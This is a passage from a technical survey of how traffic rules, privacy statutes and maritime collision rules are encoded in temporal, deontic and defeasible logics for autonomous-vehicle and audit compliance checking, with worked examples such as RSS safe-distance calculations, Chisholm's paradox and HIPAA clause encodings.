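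Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, added a reaction time and combined the checker with LTL. They first translate the legal sentence into LTL with its terms undefined, a step they call codification, and then concretise each term. They applied this method to the German overtaking rules in section 5(4) of the StVO:

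| Legal duty | LTL formula |
|---|---|
| Do not endanger following road users when moving left | `G (begin_overtaking → safe_distance_rear)` |
| Return to the right lane as soon as possible | `G (merging ↔ safe_to_return)` |
| Do not obstruct the road user being overtaken | `G (finish_overtaking → safe_distance_rear)` |

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". Rizaldi and colleagues based their choice of predicates on court decisions and legal commentaries, which say that an overtaking driver may cause the driver behind to slow down, provided that driver can do so safely. They therefore interpreted "endanger" as failing to leave a safe distance.

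To make "overtaking" measurable, the formalisation defines four moments: the car first touches the lane divider, is fully in the left lane, touches the divider again, and is fully back in its original lane. It models lanes as areas between two boundary lines, and an Isabelle proof shows that the functions for detecting lane changes are correct. The distance predicates use the extended checker. The resulting monitor converts a recording of positions and speeds into a trace of true and false predicates, then evaluates the LTL formulas on that trace. Isabelle generated the monitor's code too, although the demonstration used ordinary floating-point numbers instead of the exact real numbers used in the proofs.

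In the demonstration, a simulated car starting at 16.7 m/s overtook one travelling at 11.1 m/s. It satisfied the rules on endangering and obstructing others but failed the rule on returning as soon as possible. One reason is that the formula for returning requires the car to start its return at every moment when returning is safe and at no other. Since `merging` marks only the instant when the return starts, and returning can remain safe for many seconds, hardly any real overtake could satisfy the formula as printed.

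The checker also counts an overtaking car's return to its lane as safe very early. If the car is still travelling at 16.7 m/s, a gap of about 1.4 metres is enough, because it is pulling away from the slower car. The Highway Code's two-second gap is about 22 metres at the slower car's speed.

Rizaldi and colleagues found that the run passes when "if and only if" is weakened to "only if", so that the car may return only when it is safe. But a car that stays in the left lane forever would then pass too. They suggest using STL for the missing requirement to return, since it can set a time limit. The Isabelle proofs did not reveal the problem because they establish that the program matches the definitions, and the problem was in the LTL formula.

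### A 60-metre gap at 30 m/s

Suppose two cars are driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 60 metres between them. This gap satisfies a common German rule of thumb, which is to keep half the speedometer reading in metres (54 metres at this speed). It also exactly matches the two-second gap in the Highway Code. But according to Rizaldi and colleagues' legal analysis, German law fixes no value, and a gap is sufficient if the following vehicle could stop in an emergency, given the road surface and both vehicles' speeds.

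A stricter test comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who allowed for everything that others might do could never leave the car park, so RSS specifies which behaviour a driver has to allow for. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is:

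```
d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − w² / (2·B)
```

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at B while the rear car accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at b. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose the response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 3 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

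1. During the response time, the rear car travels 30 + 1.5 = 31.5 metres and reaches 33 m/s.
2. It then needs 33² / 8 = 136.1 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops within 30² / 16 = 56.3 metres.
4. The minimum gap is therefore about 111.4 metres.

The 60-metre gap fails this test by about 51 metres. With the same values, it would be long enough only if both cars were doing about 70 km/h or less. The formulas from Munich give other answers again:

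| Source of the threshold | Response time | Braking, rear / front | Required gap | Margin at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and Althoff | none | equal | above 0 m | +60 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 s | 10 / 10.5 m/s² | 11.1 m | +48.9 m |
| Rizaldi and colleagues, 2017 | 1 s | 8 / 8 m/s² | 30 m | +30 m |
| Half the speedometer | – | – | 54 m | +6 m |
| RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | 1 s | 4 / 8 m/s² | 111.4 m | −51.4 m |

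All five thresholds fit the same formula, `G (following → safe_distance)`, so the verdict in this example depends entirely on the concretisation. The parameters can matter even more than the choice of distance formula. If the rear car in the RSS calculation brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap drops to about 43 metres and the 60-metre gap passes. A report that a car "keeps a safe distance" should therefore state the response time and both braking values. Maierhofer and colleagues used a short response time that suits an automated car, but they applied it to recorded traffic, where only about 63% of vehicles kept even the resulting distance throughout.

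A mathematical proof doesn't settle which threshold to use. An Isabelle proof shows that the gap given by the 2017 formula prevents a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove their result by induction. Before any rear-end collision the gap must change from safe to unsafe, and at that moment the rear car still has enough room to respond and stop. If it responds properly each time, it never hits the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports another proof for RSS, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Each proof assumes limits on how the vehicles respond and brake, so the RSS guarantee no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than B.

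Setting B higher makes the assumption safer but the driving more cautious. With no limit on B, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary, and in the example it would need a gap of about 168 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the parameters, because these values determine what each driver may assume about other people. They add that the values could differ between human drivers and automated cars, and between dry and icy roads. Giving regulators the choice seems right, since an engineer who picks B is deciding how much risk other road users have to accept.

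RSS also differs from the simple "always" rule because it treats a short gap as a "dangerous" situation that requires a response, not as a violation in itself. During the response time the rear car must not accelerate by more than a, and after that it must brake by at least b for as long as the danger lasts. A car that is suddenly 60 metres behind another has therefore not yet broken the rule, but it does so if it continues at a steady 30 m/s after the response time.

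### Checking a digital rule against a second version

Someone who has settled on a threshold can still write the wrong formula. Harper and colleagues relied on people to compare their checks with the Highway Code. Wan, Wang and colleagues automate part of the comparison in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (2024), a joint project between Huawei and a road-safety institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. They write each rule twice, as an MTL formula and as a state machine, and use a computer to look for any situation in which the two disagree.

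Their worked example is a Chinese rule against changing lanes several times in a row. The researchers first made it measurable by requiring an interval of T seconds, typically 10, between two lane changes in the same direction. The state machine has five states: free to move either way, crossing to the left, recently moved left, crossing to the right, and recently moved right. If a car that has recently moved left starts to cross left again, the machine records a violation. Moving back to the right is not a violation, and after T seconds in its new lane the car is free to move either way again.

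The model checker TLC then compares the two versions, checking that the formula is false at exactly the moments when the state machine records a violation. TLC also tests the formula against a list of properties the rule should have. For instance, three moves to the left within T seconds should count as two violations, while a move left, then right, then left again should count as none. For traces of 25 seconds in one-second steps, TLC searched 16,666,625 states and found no disagreement.

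Wan and colleagues also tried the method on a plausible but faulty formula. For moves to the left, it amounts to this:

```
G (cross_left → ¬O(0,T] cross_left)
```

The formula forbids any move to the left within T seconds of the previous one, so it wrongly penalises a driver who moves left, right and left again. TLC found that the formula conflicted with both the state machine and the property covering this case. The method is useful because people can easily overlook such errors when reading a formula.

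TLC shows only that two formal versions of the rule agree, so Wan and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the correct formula is consistent with the natural-language rule. People still have to judge whether the state machine matches the law. Wan and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee this absolutely, but argue that a state diagram is easier to compare with the law than a formula is. The same people may also build the same misunderstanding into both versions.

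They also digitised the safe-distance rule, using time headway, the time the following car needs to cover the gap. They tested this rule only in simulation, with a threshold of 100 metres, so the 60-metre gap would be 40 metres too short. If they had run the rule through TLC, a formula and a state machine could have agreed in every state whether both used 100 metres or both used 54.

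## Whether temporal logic can express obligations and exceptions

A temporal formula such as `G (following → safe_distance)` describes only what happens. But the legal duty still applies to a driver who is breaking it, and breaking it can create further duties, such as dropping back.

Suppose an engineer uses "and" to join this formula to the rule that a car which gets too close must brake until the distance is safe again. The combined formula is false for every car that ever gets too close, whether or not it then brakes. Checking the two rules separately distinguishes the cars that brake from those that don't, which may be enough for a monitor. But neither formula expresses that braking makes up for the short gap.

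Reasoning about duties is harder than monitoring them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, point out that `G p` ("p is always true") implies `p`. If `G` meant "it is obligatory that", drivers would automatically fulfil every obligation. A violation would be the contradiction `G p ∧ ¬p`, from which any conclusion follows, so the logic could not be used to work out what the driver should do next. They separate four statements that a temporal formula tends to conflate: a car will change lanes (perhaps because it skids), can change lanes, sees to it that it changes lanes, and ought to change lanes.

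### Standard deontic logic and Chisholm's example

Standard deontic logic adds an operator O for obligation. `O p` means that p holds in every ideal version of the world. The actual world need not be ideal, so `O p ∧ ¬p` describes a violation. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. The logic assumes that nobody is obliged both to do something and not to do it.

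The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that this logic has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise because somebody has violated another obligation. The example has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: `O go`.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: `O (go → tell)`.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: `¬go → O ¬tell`.
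4. Jones does not go: `¬go`.

The first two sentences imply that in every ideal world Jones goes, and that he tells the neighbours if he goes, so `O tell` follows. The last two imply `O ¬tell`. The logic doesn't allow both, although the English sentences are consistent. Rewriting the third as `O (¬go → ¬tell)` removes the contradiction but makes the sentence empty, because Jones never stays at home in an ideal world. The logic only distinguishes ideal worlds from non-ideal ones, whereas the third sentence is about the best thing to do when the ideal is no longer possible.

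Dyadic deontic logic solves this problem by attaching a condition to each obligation and ranking possible worlds from better to worse. `O(¬tell | ¬go)` means that Jones doesn't tell the neighbours in the best of the worlds where he stays at home. It is compatible with `O(tell | go)`, because the two obligations concern different worlds.

### Governatori's privacy example

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that linear temporal logic may be unsuitable for checking compliance with real norms. The argument uses an invented privacy act, modelled on Australian privacy law, with three sections:

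- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector has permission to collect personal information.

The obvious encoding of a prohibition is `G ¬personal`, meaning that nobody ever collects personal information. For the defence, one might write a rule that begins "if `G ¬personal` and `personal`", but that condition is a contradiction and the rule would never apply. Governatori therefore defines a new operator, ⊗. The formula `¬personal ⊗ destroy` is true if the organisation never collects personal information, or if it does so at some moment and destroys the information then or later. The whole act becomes:

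```
N1   ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy)
N2   order → F personal
N3   G ¬personal → G ¬medical
N4   F personal → F medical
```

N2 and N4 use `F` ("eventually") for permission. In deontic logic, an action is permitted if there is no obligation not to do it. If `G ¬personal` encodes the prohibition, the permission is its negation, `¬G ¬personal`, which is equivalent to `F personal`.

Suppose an organisation never has a court order. At moment 1 it collects personal and medical information, and at moment 2 it destroys the personal information unread.

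1. N1 holds, because the destruction makes up for the illegal collection.
2. N2 holds trivially, because there is no court order.
3. N3 holds trivially up to moment 1, because the organisation does collect personal information. From moment 2 it collects nothing more, so N3 still holds.
4. N4 holds, because the organisation collects medical information as well as personal information.

A checker would therefore report full compliance. But the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting medical information was illegal, and nothing has compensated for that violation. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed.

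The encoding wrongly treats "has permission to collect" as "collects at some point", so breaking section 1 provides the permission that section 3 requires. The literal encoding of section 40(5) of the Nationality Act had the same fault, since it derived compliance from the act that might be a breach. N4 also wrongly classes an organisation as non-compliant if it has a court order and collects only personal information, although permission to collect medical information is not a duty to do so.

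Governatori agrees that `F` is a poor way to express permission, but replies that it is the natural choice if permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, and that LTL has no permissions without it. The argument therefore assumes that prohibitions are "always not" formulas, that permission is defined from them, that some norm depends on a permission, and that a violation counts as compliant if somebody has made up for it.

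### Testing the replies

A different encoding gives the right verdict:

```
G (personal → (order ∨ F destroy))
G (medical → order)
```

The organisation breaks the second formula at moment 1. These formulas also match Governatori's list of which situations comply, except that they do not distinguish an organisation that never collected anything illegally from one that did and then destroyed what it had collected.

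Governatori concedes that the example defeats one formalisation, not LTL itself. People could instead identify all the lawful runs and derive formulas from them, but Governatori calls this useless because they would already have done the legal reasoning. That criticism applies only partly to the two formulas above, which come from the text of the act. Still, somebody had to notice that having permission to collect personal information amounts to having a court order. If the legislature later made consent a second ground for collection, both formulas would need changing. A programmer could avoid this by adding a predicate `may_collect` and defining it once. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object to adding a predicate for every new concept, but the encoding is still possible, though less convenient.

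Governatori shows that the paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, so switching to that logic doesn't help. If a state with a compensated violation counts as legal, and an act is permitted when it occurs in at least one legal state, then the violation is permitted. Governatori conjectures that every logic that defines permission this way has the same problem.

A dyadic logic can avoid this problem by ranking the compensated violation below full compliance. In the best worlds without a court order, nobody collects personal information, so collecting it is not permitted and the ban on medical information stands. But the result depends on the condition, because many dyadic logics count whatever the condition includes as permitted. If the condition is that the organisation has collected the data without an order, then collecting it counts as permitted.

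Governatori's example is strong evidence against inferring permission from a trace, but weaker evidence against temporal logic. An engineer can safely use LTL for such norms as long as something other than `F` determines who has permission.

### Exceptions and priorities in Queensland's overtaking rules

Defeasible deontic logic derives permissions from rules. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, use it for Rule 140, under which a driver must not overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can safely overtake. With shorter predicate names, their encoding is:

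```
r140:                                     => [F] overtake
r140exc: clear_view & can_safely_overtake => [P] overtake
r140exc >> r140
```

Here `[F]` means "forbidden", not "eventually", and `[P]` means "permitted". The arrow `=>` marks a defeasible rule, whose conclusion holds unless something defeats it. Rule `r140` has no conditions, so overtaking is forbidden by default. When the driver has a clear view and can overtake safely, the exception also applies, and the two rules' conclusions conflict. The last line gives the exception priority, so the program concludes that the driver may overtake. Without that line it would draw neither conclusion, because the logic does not resolve conflicts between rules of equal priority.

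The logic has two other kinds of rule. Strict rules have no exceptions, for example that a motorbike is a vehicle. Defeaters block a conclusion without establishing the opposite one. The version of Rule 141, on overtaking to the left of a vehicle, in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* has one general prohibition and seven permissions, covering cases such as bicycles, multi-lane roads and vehicles turning right. Splitting a rule up this way doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. The law allows drivers to pass a stationary vehicle on the left if they can do so safely, but the encoded exception uses a predicate about overtaking safely "in a marked lane". On a road without marked lanes, the program could therefore prohibit a manoeuvre the law allows.

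The same notation works for the privacy act:

```
                => [F] personal
order           => [P] personal
                => [F] medical
[P] personal    => [P] medical
```

Each permission has priority over the matching prohibition. Without a court order, no rule produces `[P] personal`, whatever the organisation does, so the ban on medical information remains in force. The logic also has an operator for compensatory obligations, which can represent the defence of destroying the data.

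Bhuiyan and colleagues present the logic as a way to handle vague terms as well as exceptions, but their system resolves the vague terms before it applies the logic. A database describes the vehicle and its surroundings at each moment, with 222 moments for one 11.1-second manoeuvre. The researchers wrote 694 queries for the overtaking rules. The program uses the answers to calculate, for example, whether the distance is safe, and then marks `can_safely_overtake` as true or false. A temporal formula could use the same predicate, so the choice of logic doesn't affect how vague the rule is.

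The workshop version also reports a test with 40 simulated manoeuvres, 16 clearly legal or illegal and 24 close to a threshold. Drivers and domain experts agreed with the program's verdict 84% of the time on the clear cases and 59% on the borderline ones. The researchers take the lower figure as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline. They may be right, but any verdict will get about that much agreement when people are split almost evenly, so the test can't show whether the thresholds were good. The 84% is more informative, and it is not especially high for manoeuvres designed to be clear.

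The printed rules have no temporal operators, so order and duration have to be worked out beforehand and stored in the predicates. Chan, Li and colleagues, in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, combine time, obligation and defeasibility in one logic. It also allows the person in charge of an obligation to differ from whoever carries out the action, which is useful when the car is driving and a passenger misbehaves.

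### Exceptions inside a temporal formula

Temporal logic can represent an exception if someone writes it into the general rule, as Maierhofer and colleagues did for cars that cut in. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, apply the method to a German red-light rule. In simplified form, their formula is:

```
G ((at_junction ∧ red) →
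     ((before_line ∧ stopped) ∨ (priority_vehicle_behind ∧ crosses_line)))
```

In Manas and Paschke's formalisation, a car at a red light must either have stopped before the line or be crossing it with an ambulance or other priority vehicle behind. They call their approach hierarchical because they represent each formula as a tree, with predicates as the leaves and operators such as "and" as the branching points, so an exception can be added as a new branch. They don't rank the rules, and say that ranking is needed to generate a trajectory but not to monitor one.

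Manas and Paschke tested two situations, the red light with a priority vehicle and a green light with a pedestrian on the crossing. For each, they took a scenario from CommonRoad, a collection of simulated traffic scenes, and made a second version by altering the car's recorded positions. In the altered red-light scenario, the car stays behind the line and the priority vehicle hits it. They count this as a violation, because the car should have made way. But a car that has stopped before the line satisfies their printed formula, whatever is behind it, because the "or" permits crossing without requiring it. A duty to make way would need its own formula, such as `G ((red ∧ priority_vehicle_behind) → F[0,t] crosses_line)`, where t is a time limit.

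The seven exceptions to Rule 141 would fit into one temporal formula in the same way, as seven alternatives. But the formula is harder to maintain, because each new exception means editing the general rule, and an exception to an exception means editing the exception too. In defeasible logic, the programmer adds a rule and a line giving its priority, without changing the existing rules. Both methods improve on a rule with no exceptions, but only for exceptions that somebody anticipated.

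### Deriving obligations from an agent's choices

An engineer can rank the possible futures and derive duties from the ranking, instead of writing down what to do after each violation. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) does this with dominance act utilitarianism, a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. The model is a tree of possible futures, each with a numerical value, and each action rules out some of them. One action dominates another if it is better whatever other agents do, and an action is optimal if no other action dominates it. An agent ought to ensure p if every optimal action guarantees p.

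One example is a car behind a slower one on a two-way road. The model assigns a higher value to staying in lane than to moving into the oncoming lane, so the car ought not to change lanes. If it changes lanes anyway, the best remaining futures are those in which it returns quickly, so the model yields a new obligation to return within two time steps. This obligation does not need a separate rule, and it does not conflict with the first because the two apply at different moments.

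The method can also produce duties that nobody intended. If the motor happens to use less energy in every optimal future, the car has an obligation to use less energy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept this as a necessary condition of the best outcome, but it is not a traffic duty in the legal sense.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also formalised four of the six rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and left out two as too vague. For the rule that right of way is "given, not taken", the obvious encoding requires each car either not to proceed or to have everyone's consent. A car sliding on a wet road cannot avoid proceeding, so this encoding would oblige it to make everybody else give way. They replaced it with an encoding in which a car that has not been given right of way does not proceed, and the group has a duty to let somebody go.

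Their 2020 paper paraphrased the rule about gaps in traffic as "you should not wait forever for a perfect gap" and encoded it as an obligation. Their 2021 paper paraphrased it as "you do not have to wait forever" and encoded it as a permission. A car that keeps waiting could therefore break the 2020 version but not the 2021 one. Writing the rule in deontic logic made this difference explicit but could not show which version was correct.

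The model checker determines whether a controller has an obligation, which is different from whether it meets one. It calculates the best and worst values that could follow each available action. It then discards any action whose best value is below another action's worst, and checks whether every remaining action guarantees the required result.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied it in 2021 to a published controller for joining and leaving a motorway. Because another car could always hit it, the controller had no obligation to avoid a collision at the next step, except after it had abandoned the manoeuvre. They then changed the model so that the other car normally avoids collisions, and gave yielding a high value. The obligation now held at the point where the car lets others pass. When they chose values that made not yielding optimal, the car gained permission to drive aggressively and lost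 the obligation not to collide.

This kind of model checking shows which duties follow from the numerical values a designer gives a controller, which helps to spot conflicts with the law. It does not formalise the law itself, because changing those values does not change anyone's legal duties, and somebody still has to specify which obligations the controller should have.

### What each logic handles, and the computing cost

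Checking a recorded trace against an LTL formula takes little computation. Proving that a system model always satisfies the formula takes time proportional to the size of the model but, in the worst case, exponential in the length of the formula. Long lists of exceptions can therefore make the proof slow. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that the time needed to draw conclusions in basic defeasible logic, without variables, grows only in proportion to the number and length of the rules.

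For unconditional obligations, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's algorithm needs an amount of computation similar to that of temporal model checking. For conditional obligations, the computation also grows exponentially with the number of steps over which the condition applies.

| | Temporal logic | Defeasible deontic logic | Dominance act utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty after a violation | Separate formula | Compensatory operator | Follows from the values |
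| Permission | Extra predicate | Derived from rules | Whatever the optimal actions leave open |
| Exceptions | Written into each rule | Separate rules with priorities | Conditional obligations |
| Order and deadlines | Built in | Needs an extension | Built in |
| Worst-case growth in cost | Exponential in formula length | Linear in rule size for the basic logic | Exponential in formula length and, for conditional duties, in the time horizon |

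These growth rates do not predict the speed of a particular program. Manas and Paschke's monitor took about 2.7 seconds per rule, which they say may be too slow for use while driving. They suggest checking exceptions only when a priority vehicle or a pedestrian is present. A designer could also use defeasible rules to determine which duties apply at each moment and temporal formulas to check whether the vehicle fulfils them in time.

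## Which rules were chosen, and which were left out

Engineers can only check a system against rules that somebody has encoded, whatever logic they use. Most encodings cover a small part of a statute or code, so the value of a compliance claim depends on how that part was chosen. "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" explains its choice, but other papers rarely list their criteria. Readers can still get a good idea of those criteria from which rules were encoded and which were left out.

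### US privacy law

The best-documented encodings are of two American laws. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, limits what hospitals and other health organisations may do with patients' information. GLBA, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, covers customer information held by financial institutions. A program can check a trace, here a log of who sent what to whom, for compliance with either law.

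Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, started from contextual integrity, a philosophical theory which holds that whether it is acceptable to pass on information depends on the norms of the context. They wanted to show that a temporal logic could express such norms, and a few examples were enough for that, so they covered only five clauses of HIPAA and four of GLBA. They used first-order linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds "for every" and "there is" to ordinary LTL, so that one formula can cover every patient and every message. However, according to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), they could enforce only formulas without these additions.

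In *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) wanted to know whether such methods would work for a whole law. They encoded every clause about transmitting information, 84 in HIPAA and 15 in GLBA. With the legal text and explanations, the encoding fills about 120 pages.

Their encoding separates positive norms, under which a transmission may occur if some condition holds, from negative norms, under which it may occur only if some condition holds. A transmission is lawful if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm:

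```
may_send = (P1 ∨ P2 ∨ ...) ∧ N1 ∧ N2 ∧ ...
```

HIPAA has 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions, because it forbids every disclosure that it does not expressly permit. GLBA has 5 negative norms and 10 exceptions, because it permits whatever it does not forbid. If a programmer leaves out one of HIPAA's permissions, the program flags a lawful disclosure and somebody will probably complain. Leaving out one of GLBA's prohibitions lets an unlawful disclosure pass, possibly without anyone noticing. Traffic codes mostly work like GLBA, so a program that encodes only part of one will tend to be too lenient.

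DeYoung and colleagues left out sections with abstract, "non-operational" requirements, such as GLBA's section 6801, on standards to keep customer records secure and confidential. No single message in a log breaks this duty, since it concerns an organisation's safeguards as a whole. But a customer whose bank loses a database may care more about section 6801 than about most of the 15 clauses in the encoding.

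DeYoung and colleagues kept clauses that depend on what somebody thinks. HIPAA allows a hospital to alert the police to a patient's death if it suspects that a crime may have caused it. Without the suspicion condition, the clause would allow hospitals to give the police information about any dead patient. The encoding therefore includes a predicate for the hospital's belief, but no program can work out whether the predicate is true, so an auditor has to decide. DeYoung and colleagues treat the purpose of a disclosure and the information contained in a free-text message in much the same way.

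Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, worked out how much of the HIPAA encoding a computer could check. The encoding contains 881 atoms, which are predicates applied to particular people, messages or times. Of these, 578 are "subjective", meaning that they need human input. Garg, Jia and Datta estimate that organisations could make 402 of the subjective atoms checkable by computer with a little design effort, such as standardising message formats. That would leave 176 atoms, a fifth of the total, that still need human input.

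Their algorithm goes through a log, settles every atom it can, and returns a shorter formula containing the questions that remain. Each atom can be true, false or unknown. One of their examples, based on HIPAA, is a duty to answer people who ask for their own records at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days at most. In simplified form:

```
request → (¬feasible U (reply ∧ within_30_days))
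```

The office must reply as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at the latest. A computer can check the deadline, but a person has to judge whether an earlier reply was feasible. If the programmer had dropped `feasible` because a computer cannot measure it, an office that waited 29 days would pass the check even if it could have replied the next day.

Garg and colleagues estimate that, with the extra design effort, the algorithm could settle every atom in 17 of the 84 clauses, at least 80% in another 24 and at least half in another 29. In six clauses it could settle none, although five of those contain only one atom. They made these counts from the encoding, before anyone had implemented the algorithm, and gave every clause equal weight because they had no data on how often each one applies.

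The design effort also shifts some of the judgement rather than removing it. If senders label each message with its contents, a program can check the label, but the label may be wrong. An employee could send a patient's diagnosis to a friend undetected by leaving it off the label.

Encoding the clauses also revealed a probable loophole. Under GLBA's section 6802(c), a company that receives customer data from a bank may pass it on only to those the bank could lawfully have shared it with. The section does not mention a company that receives the data from the first company. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that the protection ends once the data has been passed on twice, and they offer a formula that would close the gap. A program that used this formula would enforce a better rule than the one Congress passed, which is a good reason to report such loopholes to legislators.

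### Junction rules in the Highway Code

Alves, Dennis and Fisher chose the 14 Highway Code rules on junctions for *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*. These rules cover stop signs, traffic lights, turning and watching for other road users. To express them, they built a small language on top of LTL, with objects such as lanes, traffic lights and the driver's mirrors, and 14 actions such as "stop", "watch" and "enter".

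Their main example comes from Rule 170, which tells drivers to watch out for other road users and not to cross or join a road until there is a safe gap. With shorter names, the formula is:

```
G (watch U (¬crossing ∧ safe_gap)) → F enter
```

Alves and colleagues take this formula to mean that the car watches until nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, and may then enter. But `F enter` means that the car does enter at some point. Any car that enters the junction makes `F enter` true, and therefore the whole formula true, even if it pulls out in front of a lorry. Expressing the prohibition in Rule 170 requires a formula such as `G (enter → (¬crossing ∧ safe_gap))`.

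Alves and colleagues state almost exactly this property in English, but leave the full implementation and its verification to future work. Their program for controlling the vehicle also satisfies the property, because it has no plan for entering the junction unless it has recorded that nobody is crossing and that the gap is safe. The program is a BDI agent, which chooses actions using explicit "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions".

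No rule in the set is left out for being vague. Instead, the predicate `safe_gap` covers both a gap large enough to enter safely and any other situation in which the vehicle must take extra care, including crossing a box junction or waiting in a lane to turn. This keeps the language simple, but the encoding gives no distance or time for a safe gap, and sensing is outside its scope. Somebody else must therefore define the predicate on which the most dangerous decision at a junction depends. For this reason, a report that all 14 rules have been formalised would be accurate but could easily mislead.

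The choice of predicates also ties the encoding to one edition of the Code. Under Rule 170, drivers should now give way to pedestrians who are waiting to cross as well as those already crossing, but the predicate `crossing` does not cover someone standing on the kerb.

The group found that Rules 175 and 176, both on traffic lights, overlap, and suggest merging them in a digital version of the Code. They argue that a program needs consistent and unambiguous information. Repetition does little harm to a human learner and may help, so a digital code could reasonably differ from the printed one. Someone with legal authority would still have to confirm that the merged rule means the same as the original two.

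### Two ships on the open sea

Ships follow the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS). In 2021, Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff encoded part of it in temporal logic, covering collision avoidance between two power-driven vessels on the open sea. Later work on autonomous ships has built on their version, but the scope has barely grown. *Staying on Spec* (2026) still covers only encounters between two vessels, with three kinds of encounter (crossing, head-on and overtaking) and two kinds of behaviour (giving way and holding course).

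*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) sets out how the give-way rules work. An encounter predicate such as `crossing` is true when the other vessel's relative position and direction fit the description and a collision is possible. The encounter must then persist for a reaction time t:

```
persistent_crossing = ¬crossing ∧ G[Δt,t] crossing
```

The vessel must make the required change of course only if there is no crossing encounter now but there is one at every moment from the next time step Δt until time t. A collision risk that appears for an instant, perhaps because of a bad radar reading, therefore creates no duty to turn.

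This scope leaves out sailing boats, fishing vessels and narrow channels, to which other rules apply. It also leaves out situations with three ships, in which one ship may have to hold its course for another and give way to the third. The limit of two ships comes partly from the law, since COLREGS defines each encounter for a pair of vessels.

For everything else, the law relies on good seamanship. Under Rule 2 of COLREGS, following the other rules does not excuse a crew that neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". Under the same rule, special circumstances can make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Rule 8 requires crews to act in ample time and with due regard to good seamanship when avoiding a collision.

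No list of these precautions exists, so nobody can encode them one by one. A checker for two-vessel encounters may therefore pass a ship whose crew neglected an obvious precaution, or report a violation when a ship turned the "wrong" way to avoid a disaster. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), which uses the rules to restrict what a learning system may do, adds a formal emergency rule and an order of priority among the rules. This helps with emergencies that somebody has described in advance, but good seamanship matters most in unforeseen ones.

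### Prakken on Dutch traffic law

Henry Prakken's *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017) examines Dutch traffic law as a whole. Alves and colleagues describe the paper as a conceptual analysis, without an implementation or formal verification. This is more accurate than calling it a formalisation of the Dutch traffic code, as McLachlan and colleagues do.

Prakken asked how far Dutch traffic law has the features that usually make law difficult for computers: exceptions, conflicts between rules, open texture and vagueness, frequent changes, and a need for common-sense knowledge. Conflicts are much easier to deal with than some of the others, because Dutch law itself settles many of them. Instructions from a police officer take precedence over signs, and signs over the general rules. A programmer can write these priorities in a few lines of defeasible logic.

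Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act is far harder to formalise. It forbids behaviour that causes or could cause danger on the road, or that hinders or could hinder other traffic. A car could obey every specific rule and still break this one, for example by passing a group of small children at exactly the speed limit. To apply Article 5 here, a program would need information about how small children tend to behave, which no traffic code provides.

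Prakken also compared three approaches to designing law-abiding vehicles, and assessed how useful existing models of legal reasoning would be for each. Broadly, designers can give a vehicle an explicit encoding of the law to reason with as it drives, build it to behave lawfully without one, or train it on examples. Explicit reasoning makes exceptions easier to handle and decisions easier to explain. Building the law into the behaviour lets the vehicle respond faster, but designers have to foresee the situations it will face. Training could help with vague rules that are hard to define, but a car trained on human driving may also learn to speed.

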